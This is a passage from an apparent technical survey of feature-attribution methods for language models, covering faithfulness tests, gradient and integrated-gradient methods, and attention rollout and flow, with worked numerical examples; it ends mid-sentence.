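A developer can also raise the scores without improving the explanations. A text with its key words removed looks different from a normal text, so *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a detector that tells the two apart and adjusts the model's confidence to raise the scores. On a dataset of medical trial reports, this increased the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while accuracy on normal inputs stayed the same. Without the detector, the best method, LIME, scored 0.16.

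### Inputs the model never saw

The trick works because deletion tests run the model on inputs unlike its training data, which is also the main objection to these tests. If the output collapses after ten words are deleted, those words may have mattered, or the model may simply respond badly to broken text. The same objection applies to attribution by removal, and when a method and a test remove tokens in the same way, they can make the same errors. Huang and Chan note that Value Zeroing should in theory score best in a deletion test that measures changes in probability, because it measures almost the same thing, so they count how often the model's decision flips instead.

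One response, called ROAR, is to retrain the model on inputs with the top-scored features removed. The retrained model has then seen such inputs in training, but it is a different model from the one that needs explaining.

Soft tests keep the original model and remove tokens at random, with probabilities set by the scores. Each score $s_i$ must lie between 0 and 1. For Soft-NS (normalised soft sufficiency), the test keeps token $i$ with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets its embedding to zero. For Soft-NC (normalised soft comprehensiveness), it keeps the token with probability $1 - s_i$, so high-scoring tokens tend to disappear. The test then compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after, using the Hellinger distance:

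$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \Big[ \sum_{w} \big(\sqrt{p_w} - \sqrt{p'_w}\big)^2 \Big]^{1/2}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Write $\Delta_0$ for the distance when every embedding is zero, $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ for the distance when the test tends to keep high-scoring tokens and $\Delta_{\text{drop}}$ for the distance when it tends to drop them. Then

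$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{drop}}}{\Delta_0}$$

Higher scores are better for both metrics. Soft-NC can exceed 1, because removing some of the tokens sometimes changes the prediction more than removing all of them.

Soft tests use all the scores, not just their ranking, but they only partly answer the objection. In the version Huang and Chan describe, every sampled input still has some embeddings set entirely to zero, which never happens with real text. The randomness only spreads the test over many such inputs. Negative scores also have to be rescaled to between 0 and 1, so these tests can't check signs either.

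### Keeping the same amount of text

Huang and Chan found another problem with the soft tests. A method can raise its Soft-NS by giving every token a higher score, because the model then sees more of the text. With $m$ tokens, the expected number that survive in the Soft-NS test is $\sum_i s_i$, or $m$ times the average score.

They tested this on film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Random scores kept 80 tokens on average and had a Soft-NS of 0.132. Four gradient-based methods kept 18 to 21 tokens and scored between 0.086 and 0.089. Value Zeroing kept 8 and scored 0.032. By this measure, random scores were more faithful than every established method in the comparison. The bias is harder to see in Soft-NC, where random scores got 0.005 and the gradient methods got 0.005 or 0.006. Zhao and Shan's tests of ReAGent used both measures, so the bias may also have affected their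 comparison of RoBERTa's words with random ones.

The correction, called π-Soft, makes every method keep the same expected share of tokens. The tester picks a target share $\pi$ and raises each score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method and text so that the average comes out at the target:

$$\tilde{s}_i = s_i^{\alpha}, \qquad \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Raising scores between 0 and 1 to a power $\alpha$ increases them if $\alpha$ is below 1 and decreases them if it is above 1, without changing the ranking of the tokens. The average score falls steadily as $\alpha$ grows, so a bisection search can find the right value of $\alpha$.

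In the three-token example, the attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 keep 1 token on average, while a method that gave scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 would keep 1.8. To keep half the tokens, or 1.5, on average, the attention weights need $\alpha \approx 0.62$, which changes them to 0.65, 0.48 and 0.37. The other method's scores need $\alpha \approx 1.47$, which changes them to 0.86, 0.47 and 0.17. The two methods still differ in how sharply they separate A from C, which is what the test should compare.

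The tester then computes Soft-NS and Soft-NC from the adjusted scores. Soft-NC uses the adjusted probabilities to remove tokens, so $\pi$ is the share removed. Huang and Chan average 15 random samples at each of 19 targets from 0.05 to 0.95, plot the results and report the area under the curve. A high Soft-NS at small targets means the method has found a few words that are enough for the prediction. With the correction, random scores no longer score highest on Soft-NS, but most methods clearly beat them only at targets above 0.5.

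The correction doesn't change scores that are exactly zero, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. A method that gives zero to 60% of the tokens can't keep more than 40% of them, however small $\alpha$ is. A tester would have to add a small constant to the scores first, and the result could then depend on the size of the constant.

Any of these tests can use either dynamic routing, which recomputes attention after each change, or fixed routing. For fixed routing, Huang and Chan run the model once on the original text, store the attention weights and reuse them for every altered text. In the example, removing A and then B takes the output from 1.9 to −0.2 to −2 with dynamic routing, and from 1.9 to −0.1 to −0.4 with fixed routing. Once A is gone, B is the best token to remove next under either kind of routing, but the effects are larger with dynamic routing. Removing B lowers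 the output by 1.8 with dynamic routing and 0.3 with fixed routing, while removing C instead raises it by 1.2 and 0.4.

A test that holds attention weights fixed favors attribution methods that treat those weights as constants, since both leave out a token's effect on where the model attends. A high score on such a test is weak evidence of how the prediction would change if someone edited the prompt.

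### Tests with a known answer

Another approach is to build a case where the right attribution is known. A developer can plant a shortcut by training a classifier on reviews where a meaningless marker word appears in every negative review and no positive one. If adding the marker to a positive review flips the prediction, the model relies on it, and a good attribution method should rank it first. Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran a similar test, but they planted malicious instructions in the prompt instead of changing the training data.

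*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tests attribution methods on images that contain a digit and a shape. One model learns to name the digit and another learns to name the shape. Both models receive the same image, so a method that only traces outlines would produce the same map for both. The methods tested highlighted the object that decided each model's answer.

In tests based on grammatical agreement, such as Yin and Neubig's, the correct attribution is less certain because the model may rely on another cue. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the words "many" and "were" are plural too. Changing only "teenagers" and checking that the prediction changes would give stronger evidence that the model uses that word. Planted shortcuts remove much of this doubt, but a single marker word that decides the prediction is easy to find. A method that finds it may still fail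 when twenty ordinary words each contribute a little.

### Controls with random networks

Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a network's learned weights with random ones and checking whether the attribution changes. If it doesn't, it can't depend on anything the model learned. They randomised image classifiers layer by layer, starting from the output, and in a second test trained networks on shuffled labels. Plain gradients changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same map however many layers were random.

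Methods that multiply the gradient by the input still produced maps showing the outline of the bird in a photograph after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because the input is part of the product. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, so the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero for signed scores, while staying high for absolute values.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) gave the main reply in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them had helped develop LRP, which does badly on this control. When they covered parts of the image and measured the effect, LRP and Guided Backpropagation still beat gradient methods, and they offered two explanations for this.

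The first concerns noise. A method does better on the control when its maps before and after randomisation are less similar, and Binder and colleagues prove that uncorrelated maps score close to the minimum on a standard similarity measure. Random noise therefore passes easily even though it explains nothing, and noisy gradients get an unfair advantage.

They also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when only the upper part of the network is randomised. Suppose the network is $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where only the upper part $g$ has random weights. If $\phi$ ignores a patch of grass, no choice of $g$ can make the output depend on that patch, so the patch's score should stay near zero. Networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, keep even more of their behaviour. In one such network, the class scores before and after randomising a layer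 were clearly correlated. A transformer's residual stream is also built from skip connections, so transformers should keep more of their behaviour too.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* adds that the result depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed on the paper's two-object images. None of these replies defends a method whose output stays the same when every weight is random, but they show that the size of the change in output is a bad way to rank methods that pass.

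### The dead salmon argument

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "active" regions with the standard analysis of the time. The analysis had run thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has the same weakness, since many of its methods return convincing explanations for networks with random weights. It proposes a statistical test. The researcher chooses a number $T$ for how well an explanation fits, computes it for the real network, and repeats the analysis on $B$ randomised copies. The p-value is

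$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{real}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where the numerator counts the random copies that did at least as well as the real network. With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper's experiments use probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's internal activations. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The words carry much of the sentiment, and some of that information remains after they pass through random layers.

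For attribution, the paper suggests letting $T$ be the correlation between the scores and the measured effects of interventions. This would deal with Binder and colleagues' first complaint, because noise would have a correlation near zero on the real network. But a random network also computes a function of its input, and a perfect attribution method would explain that function perfectly too. If the interventions remove one token at a time, leave-one-out has a correlation of 1 on every network, so its p-value is also 1 and it fails the test. The random-network control is better suited to testing claims about what a model has learned, such as "this model relies on negation words", than to testing whether the attribution method is faithful.

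The paper calls random controls a low bar and describes a deeper problem, which is that several explanations can fit the same evidence. In its example, two internal parts, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Keeping only A reproduces the output, and so does keeping only B, so a sufficiency test can't distinguish between the two explanations. Forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 rules out the explanation that includes only B, because the output becomes 1 when that explanation implies it should be 0.

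### Agreement and validity

Better interventions can rule out wrong explanations, but they can also put a network into states it never encountered in training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, address both issues in one definition. They call an attribution faithful, for a given set of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$, if it meets two conditions. Agreement requires the scores to predict the effect of each intervention:

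$$\big|\Delta \ell_y - \widehat{\Delta \ell_y}\big| \leq \xi$$

Here $\Delta \ell_y$ is the measured change in the logit of token $y$, and $\widehat{\Delta \ell_y}$ is the change predicted from the attribution scores. The test is valid only if training prepared the model for the altered inputs.

Agreement is similar to infidelity, but it limits every error, not just the average. In the three-token example, leave-one-out agrees perfectly with single removals. When pairs are removed, its largest error is 2.19, so it would count as faithful only with a tolerance larger than the head's original output of 1.9. Whether a method is faithful therefore depends on the interventions, and a claim of faithfulness is incomplete unless it states them.

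Validity is the harder condition for existing models to meet. Training only on ordinary text does not expose a model to zeroed embeddings or blocked tokens, so a test that uses either fails the condition regardless of the scores. Guide Labs, where Madsen and colleagues work, designed its Steerling-8B model to meet this condition. Its training replaces random tokens with a mask symbol, at rates from 0% to 100%, so masked inputs resemble its training data. Fine-tuning other models on masked text can provide some of the same benefit.

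The scores can be hard to interpret even when the inputs are familiar to the model. A model trained to fill in masked words will predict a missing word from its neighbours. If the prompt mentions "New York" and the test masks "York", the model can probably recover the word, so its score will be close to zero even if the answer depends on the city. A valid test measures what a word adds to the rest of the text, which may be much less than the information the model used from it.

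## Gradient-based attribution

While leave-one-out runs the model again for every input, gradient methods score all the inputs together, because one backward pass gives the slope of the output with respect to every number in the input. For a token with embedding $x_t$, the plain gradient of an output $f$ is a vector, $\nabla_{x_t} f$. Arras and colleagues turn it into one score per token by adding up the absolute values of its entries or their squares:

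$$R_t = \lVert\nabla_{x_t} f\rVert_1 \qquad \text{or} \qquad R_t = \lVert\nabla_{x_t} f\rVert_2^2$$

These scores measure sensitivity. They are never negative, so they can't show that a token lowers the output. Gradient times input keeps the sign:

$$R_t = \nabla_{x_t} f \cdot x_t$$

Gradient times input gives each token's exact contribution in a linear model with no constant term. For any other model, it estimates how far the output would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant.

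### Two paths through an attention head

In the three-token example, the slope of the output with respect to each token's value is that token's attention weight. Multiplying each weight by its value gives 2.0, 0.3 and −0.4, the same scores that zeroing each value produces. They add up to the output, 1.9.

The tokens also affect the attention weights. The slope with respect to a token's attention logit is

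$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial e_s} = a_s\,(v_s - o)$$

which gives 1.05 for A, −0.27 for B and −0.78 for C. These add up to zero, because raising all three logits equally changes nothing. Each slope has the same sign as the token's leave-one-out score.

Both paths start from the same embedding, which supplies the token's key as well as its value. Suppose the query is fixed and the maps have no bias terms, so that $v_s = w \cdot x_s$ and $e_s = u \cdot x_s$ for some vectors $w$ and $u$. Then

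$$\nabla_{x_s} o = a_s\, w + a_s (v_s - o)\, u, \qquad \nabla_{x_s} o \cdot x_s = a_s v_s + a_s (v_s - o)\, e_s$$

For B, the value path adds 0.30 and the attention path subtracts 0.11, which leaves 0.19. A scores 2.96 and C scores −0.40. The total is 2.75, well above the actual output, so gradient times input violates conservation, which requires the scores to sum to the output. It also leaves out the attention that C takes from the other tokens, because C's logit happens to be 0 and its slope of −0.78 is multiplied by that logit. One form of relevance propagation treats attention weights as constants, which removes the attention path for every token.

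### Saturation and noise

A gradient describes a function only at one point, and that point may be unrepresentative. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function is flat beyond $x = 1$, so at $x = 2$ both the gradient and gradient times input are zero.

Attention saturates in a similar way. The gradient with respect to a token's logit is the first term of Liaw and colleagues' series for the effect of masking that token. When the token has 99% of a head's attention, this term is one hundredth of the full effect. The gradient along this path is therefore weakest where the head's attention is most concentrated on one token.

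Gradients can also be noisy. For example, the function $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ stays within 0.01 of the line $y = x$, which has a slope of 1, but its own slope varies between −9 and 11. Deep networks can have similar small ripples, and the gradient then measures the ripple instead of the trend.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added:

$$R_i = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\left[\frac{\partial f(x+\epsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

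Sarpong and Commey point out that this average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the model, but that a common variant, averaging absolute values, is not the gradient of any smoothed model. In the rippled example, noise with $\sigma = 0.005$ gives a signed average slope of 1.00, while averaging absolute values gives about 6.4. With $\sigma = 0.001$, the signed average still varies between −5 and 7. The user has to choose $\sigma$, and Arras and colleagues object that it can't be tuned without a known correct attribution for comparison.

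### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging slopes along the whole way from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For the saturating function with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path to $x = 2$ and 0 on the second half. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full change in the output.

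The scores always add up to the change from the baseline. Write $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x-x'))$ for the output at each point of the path. By the chain rule, its slope is

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(x')$, and integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores. Implementation invariance also follows, because the formula depends on $f$ only through its gradient, and two networks that compute the same function have the same gradient, however they are built.

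In the three-token example, a baseline of zero embeddings gives every token a value of 0 and a third of the attention. Integrated gradients then gives the tokens scores of 2.15, 0.28 and −0.53, which add up to 1.9. C scores lower than −0.40 because its attention weight falls from 0.33 to 0.20 along the path, and the method uses the average weight.

In practice, a program adds up gradients at a finite number of points. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* found 20 to 300 steps enough for most of its models, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. It recommends checking that the scores add up to the change in output, and taking more steps if they don't. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, so on a short prompt integrated gradients can take more compute than leave-one-out.

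### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT avoids most of that cost. It runs the model on the input and on a reference input, then compares each neuron's activation in the two runs. If a neuron applies a function $g$ to a number that is $u$ for the input and $u'$ for the reference, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule replaces the slope of $g$ with

$$m = \frac{g(u) - g(u')}{u - u'}$$

A single backward pass combines these multipliers, and the score of input $i$ is the result times $(x_i - x'_i)$. For the saturating function, the multiplier is ½ when the input moves from 0 to 2, so the score is again 1. The scores also add up to the change in output from the reference.

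However, DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* shows this with two networks:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The networks $f$ and $g$ give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), integrated gradients attributes 1.5 to the first input and −0.5 to the second in both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same attributions for $f$, but 2 and −1 for $g$. The two networks subtract the 1 at different points, which changes the finite differences but not the slopes of the whole function. Sarpong and Commey note that DeepLIFT and integrated gradients can agree closely in simple networks, but that attention and skip connections, which transformers use, break the equivalence.

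### Baselines and paths for word embeddings

Integrated gradients still needs a baseline, and text has no obvious one. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends the zero embedding because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, although no word has an embedding of exactly zero. A different baseline can change the scores. Suppose the baseline in the example is a neutral token with an attention logit of 0 and a value of 1, which is the unweighted average of the three values. B's value now equals the baseline's, so B's score comes only from its effect on attention and becomes negative.

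| Method | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times value, attention weights fixed | 2.00 | 0.30 | −0.40 | 1.90 |
| Gradient times embedding | 2.96 | 0.19 | −0.40 | 2.75 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 2.15 | 0.28 | −0.53 | 1.90 |
| Integrated gradients, neutral-token baseline | 1.73 | −0.04 | −0.79 | 0.90 |

The path also affects how the total attribution is divided among the inputs, although the total is the same for any smooth path between the same two endpoints. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), the straight path attributes the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the path. Shapley values average over paths that change one input at a time, and give each input ½.

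Researchers usually justify the straight path by arguing that it treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* claimed that no other path method does, but other researchers later found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients within a class of methods. Someone who prefers the Shapley answer for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ can still reject one of the axioms.

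With word embeddings, the straight path also passes through points that match no word. The model was never trained on such points, so its behavior there may be unreliable. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) bends the path so that its points lie close to real words. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) starts from evenly spaced points on the straight line and looks for real words near each one. Both make the individual embeddings more realistic, but the prompt as a whole may still be nonsense halfway along because each word follows its own path.

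### Grad-ELLM

Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan introduced in 2026 alongside their π-Soft tests, needs no baseline or path. It scores tokens at the attention blocks instead of at the embeddings. When the model generates token $t$, the method takes the gradient of that token's logit $\ell_t$ with respect to the attention output $o_t$ of a layer. It uses this gradient to weight the entries of each value vector:

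$$H_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial o_t[c]}\;\lambda_i\, v_{ic}\Big)$$

Here $c$ indexes the entries of the vectors, and $\lambda_i$ is a weight for token $i$. The method adds up the scores from several layers and repeats the calculation for each generated token.

The derivation treats the logit as a sum of the layers' attention outputs and approximates each term with a linear function. If $\lambda_i$ were the actual attention weights, the scores in the example would be 2.0, 0.3 and 0, with the ReLU setting C's negative score to 0. But Huang and Chan found that softmax weights concentrate on too few tokens, so they use the query-key products instead, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This changes the weights to 1, 0.44 and 0, and the scores to 4, 0.44 and 0. The scores no longer add up to the output, and the token with the lowest query-key product always gets a score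 of zero, whatever its value.

On film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method took 0.32 seconds per review, compared with 6.45 for integrated gradients with 16 steps and 45.2 for Value Zeroing. The method did best on average on π-Soft-NC, but not on π-Soft-NS. Huang and Chan chose the number of layers for each model and dataset by its results on these same measures, which probably favours their method. In later layers, the value vector at a position also already contains information from other tokens, so a high score for the position does not necessarily mean that its original word mattered.

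### What complete and linear methods can miss

Linearity extends the additivity axiom of Shapley values to weighted sums of models. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that any complete and linear method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near the input, such as whether a small increase in one feature would raise the output. The result requires a class of models flexible enough to bend between the input and the baseline, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

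A complete, linear attribution method can give the same score to two functions that respond in opposite directions to a small change in the input. Take $f(x) = x$ at the input 1, with a baseline of 0, and add $b(x) = 3x(1-x)$. Since $b$ is zero at both points, a complete method gives it a score of 0, so by linearity $f$ and $f + b$ both get a score of 1. But at the input, $f$ has a slope of 1 and $f + b$ has a slope of −2, so a small increase in $x$ raises the first output and lowers the second. The same construction works with many inputs if the method gives zero to inputs that a function ignores, as integrated gradients and Shapley values do.

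For a language model, $b$ could change the output at the embedding of another word without changing it at the original word or the baseline. A high score for "dog" therefore doesn't guarantee that replacing it with "cat" would change the answer.

The theorem does not rule out every use of attribution. The plain gradient, which isn't complete, gives the right slope in this example. Complete methods correctly divide up the change in output from the baseline, which some defenders would say is all they are meant to do. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) draws this distinction between SHAP, which divides up the model's output, and counterfactual explanations, which give an input with a different prediction. This is a fair defence of the formula, but it doesn't justify using the scores to decide which word to edit.

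Another reply is that the theorem allows models far wilder than real ones. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, stress how general its assumptions are. They also prove that, for smooth models, a complete and linear method that gives zero to irrelevant inputs equals the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method is also stable under small changes to the model, the size of the remainder is at most

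$$\frac{L\, d\, M}{2}$$

where $L$ measures that stability, $d$ is the number of inputs and $M$ is the model's maximum curvature. For a nearly linear model, the scores therefore do reveal the slopes. The guarantee is weak for a language model, though, because a prompt of 1,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers each has a $d$ of about 4 million.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) turn this reply into a general condition. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on other inputs more than the original prediction does alone. By this definition, even the plain gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. If an output is 1 and its slope is 2, the output one unit away could still be anything. But if the curvature is at most 1 in magnitude, that output must lie between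 2.5 and 3.5. They prove their results for tabular data, and users of a language model rarely have a useful bound on its curvature.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual features. It proves that ordinary attributions can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that grouped attributions avoid this failure. Groups help when words matter only in combination, but they don't remove the problem Bilodeau and colleagues found, because an added function can still be zero at both the baseline and the input when features are grouped.

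Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. Attribution can still suggest what to test. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* applied integrated gradients to a model that sorts questions by type and found that the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question. A developer could check this by swapping in other names.

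## Attention weights and forward tracing across layers

A transformer computes its attention weights on every forward pass, so mapping them requires no extra runs or gradients. Because each head's weights add up to 1, they look like shares of responsibility, and researchers have often highlighted the words with the largest weights as the reason for a prediction.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

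Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on models other than transformers. Most had a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word, followed by a single attention layer that averages those vectors. The models classified text, answered questions and judged whether one sentence follows from another.

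Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, the correlation was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with leave-one-out. On a task that involved telling hockey posts from baseball posts, both were around 0.1. Gradients and leave-one-out usually agreed more with each other than with attention. When they replaced the recurrent network with a layer that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. They suspect that the recurrent network causes the mismatch, because each of its vectors can contain information from every word in the text.

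Jain and Wallace's second test changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the prediction, even when one word had received most of the attention. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01, and the difference they found was often close to the maximum possible. For one negative review, the model had attended mainly to "waste", but it gave the same score with its attention on "was". They argue that both words can't be responsible. The main exception was a task of detecting diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words were enough to identify the positive cases and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

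Such alternative weights are easy to find in the three-token example too. Weights of 0.3, 0.7 and 0 also give an output of 1.9, but B now has the largest weight instead of A. Fixing one output number removes only one degree of freedom, which leaves many in a film review, where the average length is 179 tokens.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but used this point against the second test. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand for each text, whereas a real model computes them with parameters that it learned together with everything else. They ran four experiments of their own:

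- They froze the attention weights at equal values. On two news datasets accuracy barely changed, so altering the attention there says nothing about whether attention explains predictions. On the diabetes task the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.78 to 0.71.
- They trained eight models that differed only in their random starting point. For the negative diabetes cases, attention already varied widely among these models, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found there less striking.
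- They trained whole models to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, but for the same change in predictions the attention moved less than in the text-by-text search.
- They gave the attention weights to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews this model scored 0.91 with the original weights, 0.86 with equal weights and 0.70 with weights from the models trained to attend elsewhere.

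The last experiment is good evidence that trained attention tends to focus on informative words. But an attribution is a claim that this model's output for this text depended on those words, and the correlation test comes closer to checking that. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone who wants faithful token scores would choose attention over methods designed to produce them, and it is hard to see a good reason to choose raw attention weights.

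### Attention rollout

Attention weights are harder to interpret in transformers because they have many attention layers. Above the first layer, a large weight on position 3 applies to a vector that already contains information from other positions. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural, and compared its attention weights with the effect of blanking out each word. The rank correlation between the two was 0.69 in the first layer but between −0.11 and 0.29 in the layers above.

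Their first remedy, attention rollout, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers:

$$\tilde{A}^{(l)} = A^{(l)}\,\tilde{A}^{(l-1)}$$

Each entry of the product adds up all the paths from an input token to a position in layer $l$, with each path weighted by the product of the attention weights along it. Consider two tokens and two layers, where the first token can attend only to itself:

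$$W^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last position reaches token one both directly in the second layer, with weight 0.2, and through its own position, with weight 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Adding these gives token one 0.6, and token two gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

This calculation ignores the residual stream, which carries each position's vector past the attention block unchanged. A layer computes $V + WV = (W + I)V$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so Abnar and Zuidema add the identity to each attention matrix and rescale:

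$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

The second rows become (0.25, 0.75) and (0.1, 0.9). Token one now gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325, and token two gets 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, which reverses the ranking.

The result depends heavily on the equal split between attention and the residual path. If attention supplies a share $m$ of each new vector and the residual path supplies the rest, token two's score is $(1 - 0.5m)(1 - 0.2m)$. Token one leads only when $m$ is above about 0.81, and at $m = 0.2$ token two gets 86%. The equal split probably gives attention too much influence. It implies that when a token attends mostly to other tokens, nearly half of its new vector comes from context, but *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measured the share from context in models like BERT and found it considerably below half.

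Rollout is also biased in models that generate text from left to right. The first token can attend only to itself, so any credit that reaches its position stays there. If the second row of every layer's attention matrix were (0.5, 0.5), the second token would keep 75% of its credit per layer and have about 3% left after 12 layers, whatever the two words were. Abnar and Zuidema warn about this bias and recommend normalising for the number of tokens each position can see. *AtMan* (2023), which adapted rollout to a generative model that reads images, found large artefacts at the last two image patches and suggests they may occur because positions cannot attend to later ones.

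### Attention flow

Attention flow treats the same weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes, and computes the largest flow that can pass from the last position down to each token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the two-token case with the residual path included, the flow to token one is 0.1 directly plus 0.25 through the second position, for a total of 0.35. The flow to token two is the smaller of 0.9 and 0.75, which is 0.75. The scores add up to 1.1 because the method computes each flow separately, so both can use the same pipe.

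In the verb experiment, rollout and flow both raised the correlation with blanking in the top layer from 0.29 to about 0.7. On a second model, trained to classify sentiment, all three methods had correlations below 0.15 with input gradients. Flow also requires a lot of computation. Doubling the number of tokens multiplies the computation by about 4 for rollout and about 16 for flow, and *AtMan* describes flow as too slow for large language models.

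Neither method can show whether a token supports or opposes the prediction. Given a sentence with the subject "article" and the distracting plural "systems" just before the verb, the verb model correctly chose a singular verb, and both methods gave both nouns high scores. The scores would have been the same for a plural verb, because the calculation doesn't use the output. Rollout also leaves out the values and the feed-forward blocks, as You and colleagues point out. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses rollout, but only to describe how attention passes information along, not what happens to the model's vectors.

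### Including the values

A head multiplies each attention weight by a value, so a large weight on a tiny value has little effect. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measure the length of the whole product:

$$\lVert a_{ts}\, f(x_s) \rVert$$

Here $f$ applies the head's value map and then its part of the output map. The result is the vector the head would add to the residual stream if it attended only to position $s$.

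Many of BERT's attention heads put large weights on the separator, a marker placed after each passage in the input, yet earlier work had found that changing those weights hardly affects the predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues explained this by finding that the separator's transformed vectors are short where its weights are large (rank correlation −0.69). The product of weight and vector is therefore small, which fits the idea that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing to add. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their attention weights were no lower.

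In the three-token example, the lengths are 2.0, 0.3 and 0.4, so C now ranks above B. A more general weakness is that length has no sign, so two long vectors pointing in opposite directions both score highly even though they cancel. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) add in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* that a few entries in BERT's vectors are extremely large and dominate the usual Euclidean length, which squares every entry.

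Their method, ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), scores each position by how close its vector comes to the output of the attention block. Write $y$ for that output, including the residual path and normalisation, and $z_j$ for the part that comes from position $j$. The contribution of position $j$ is

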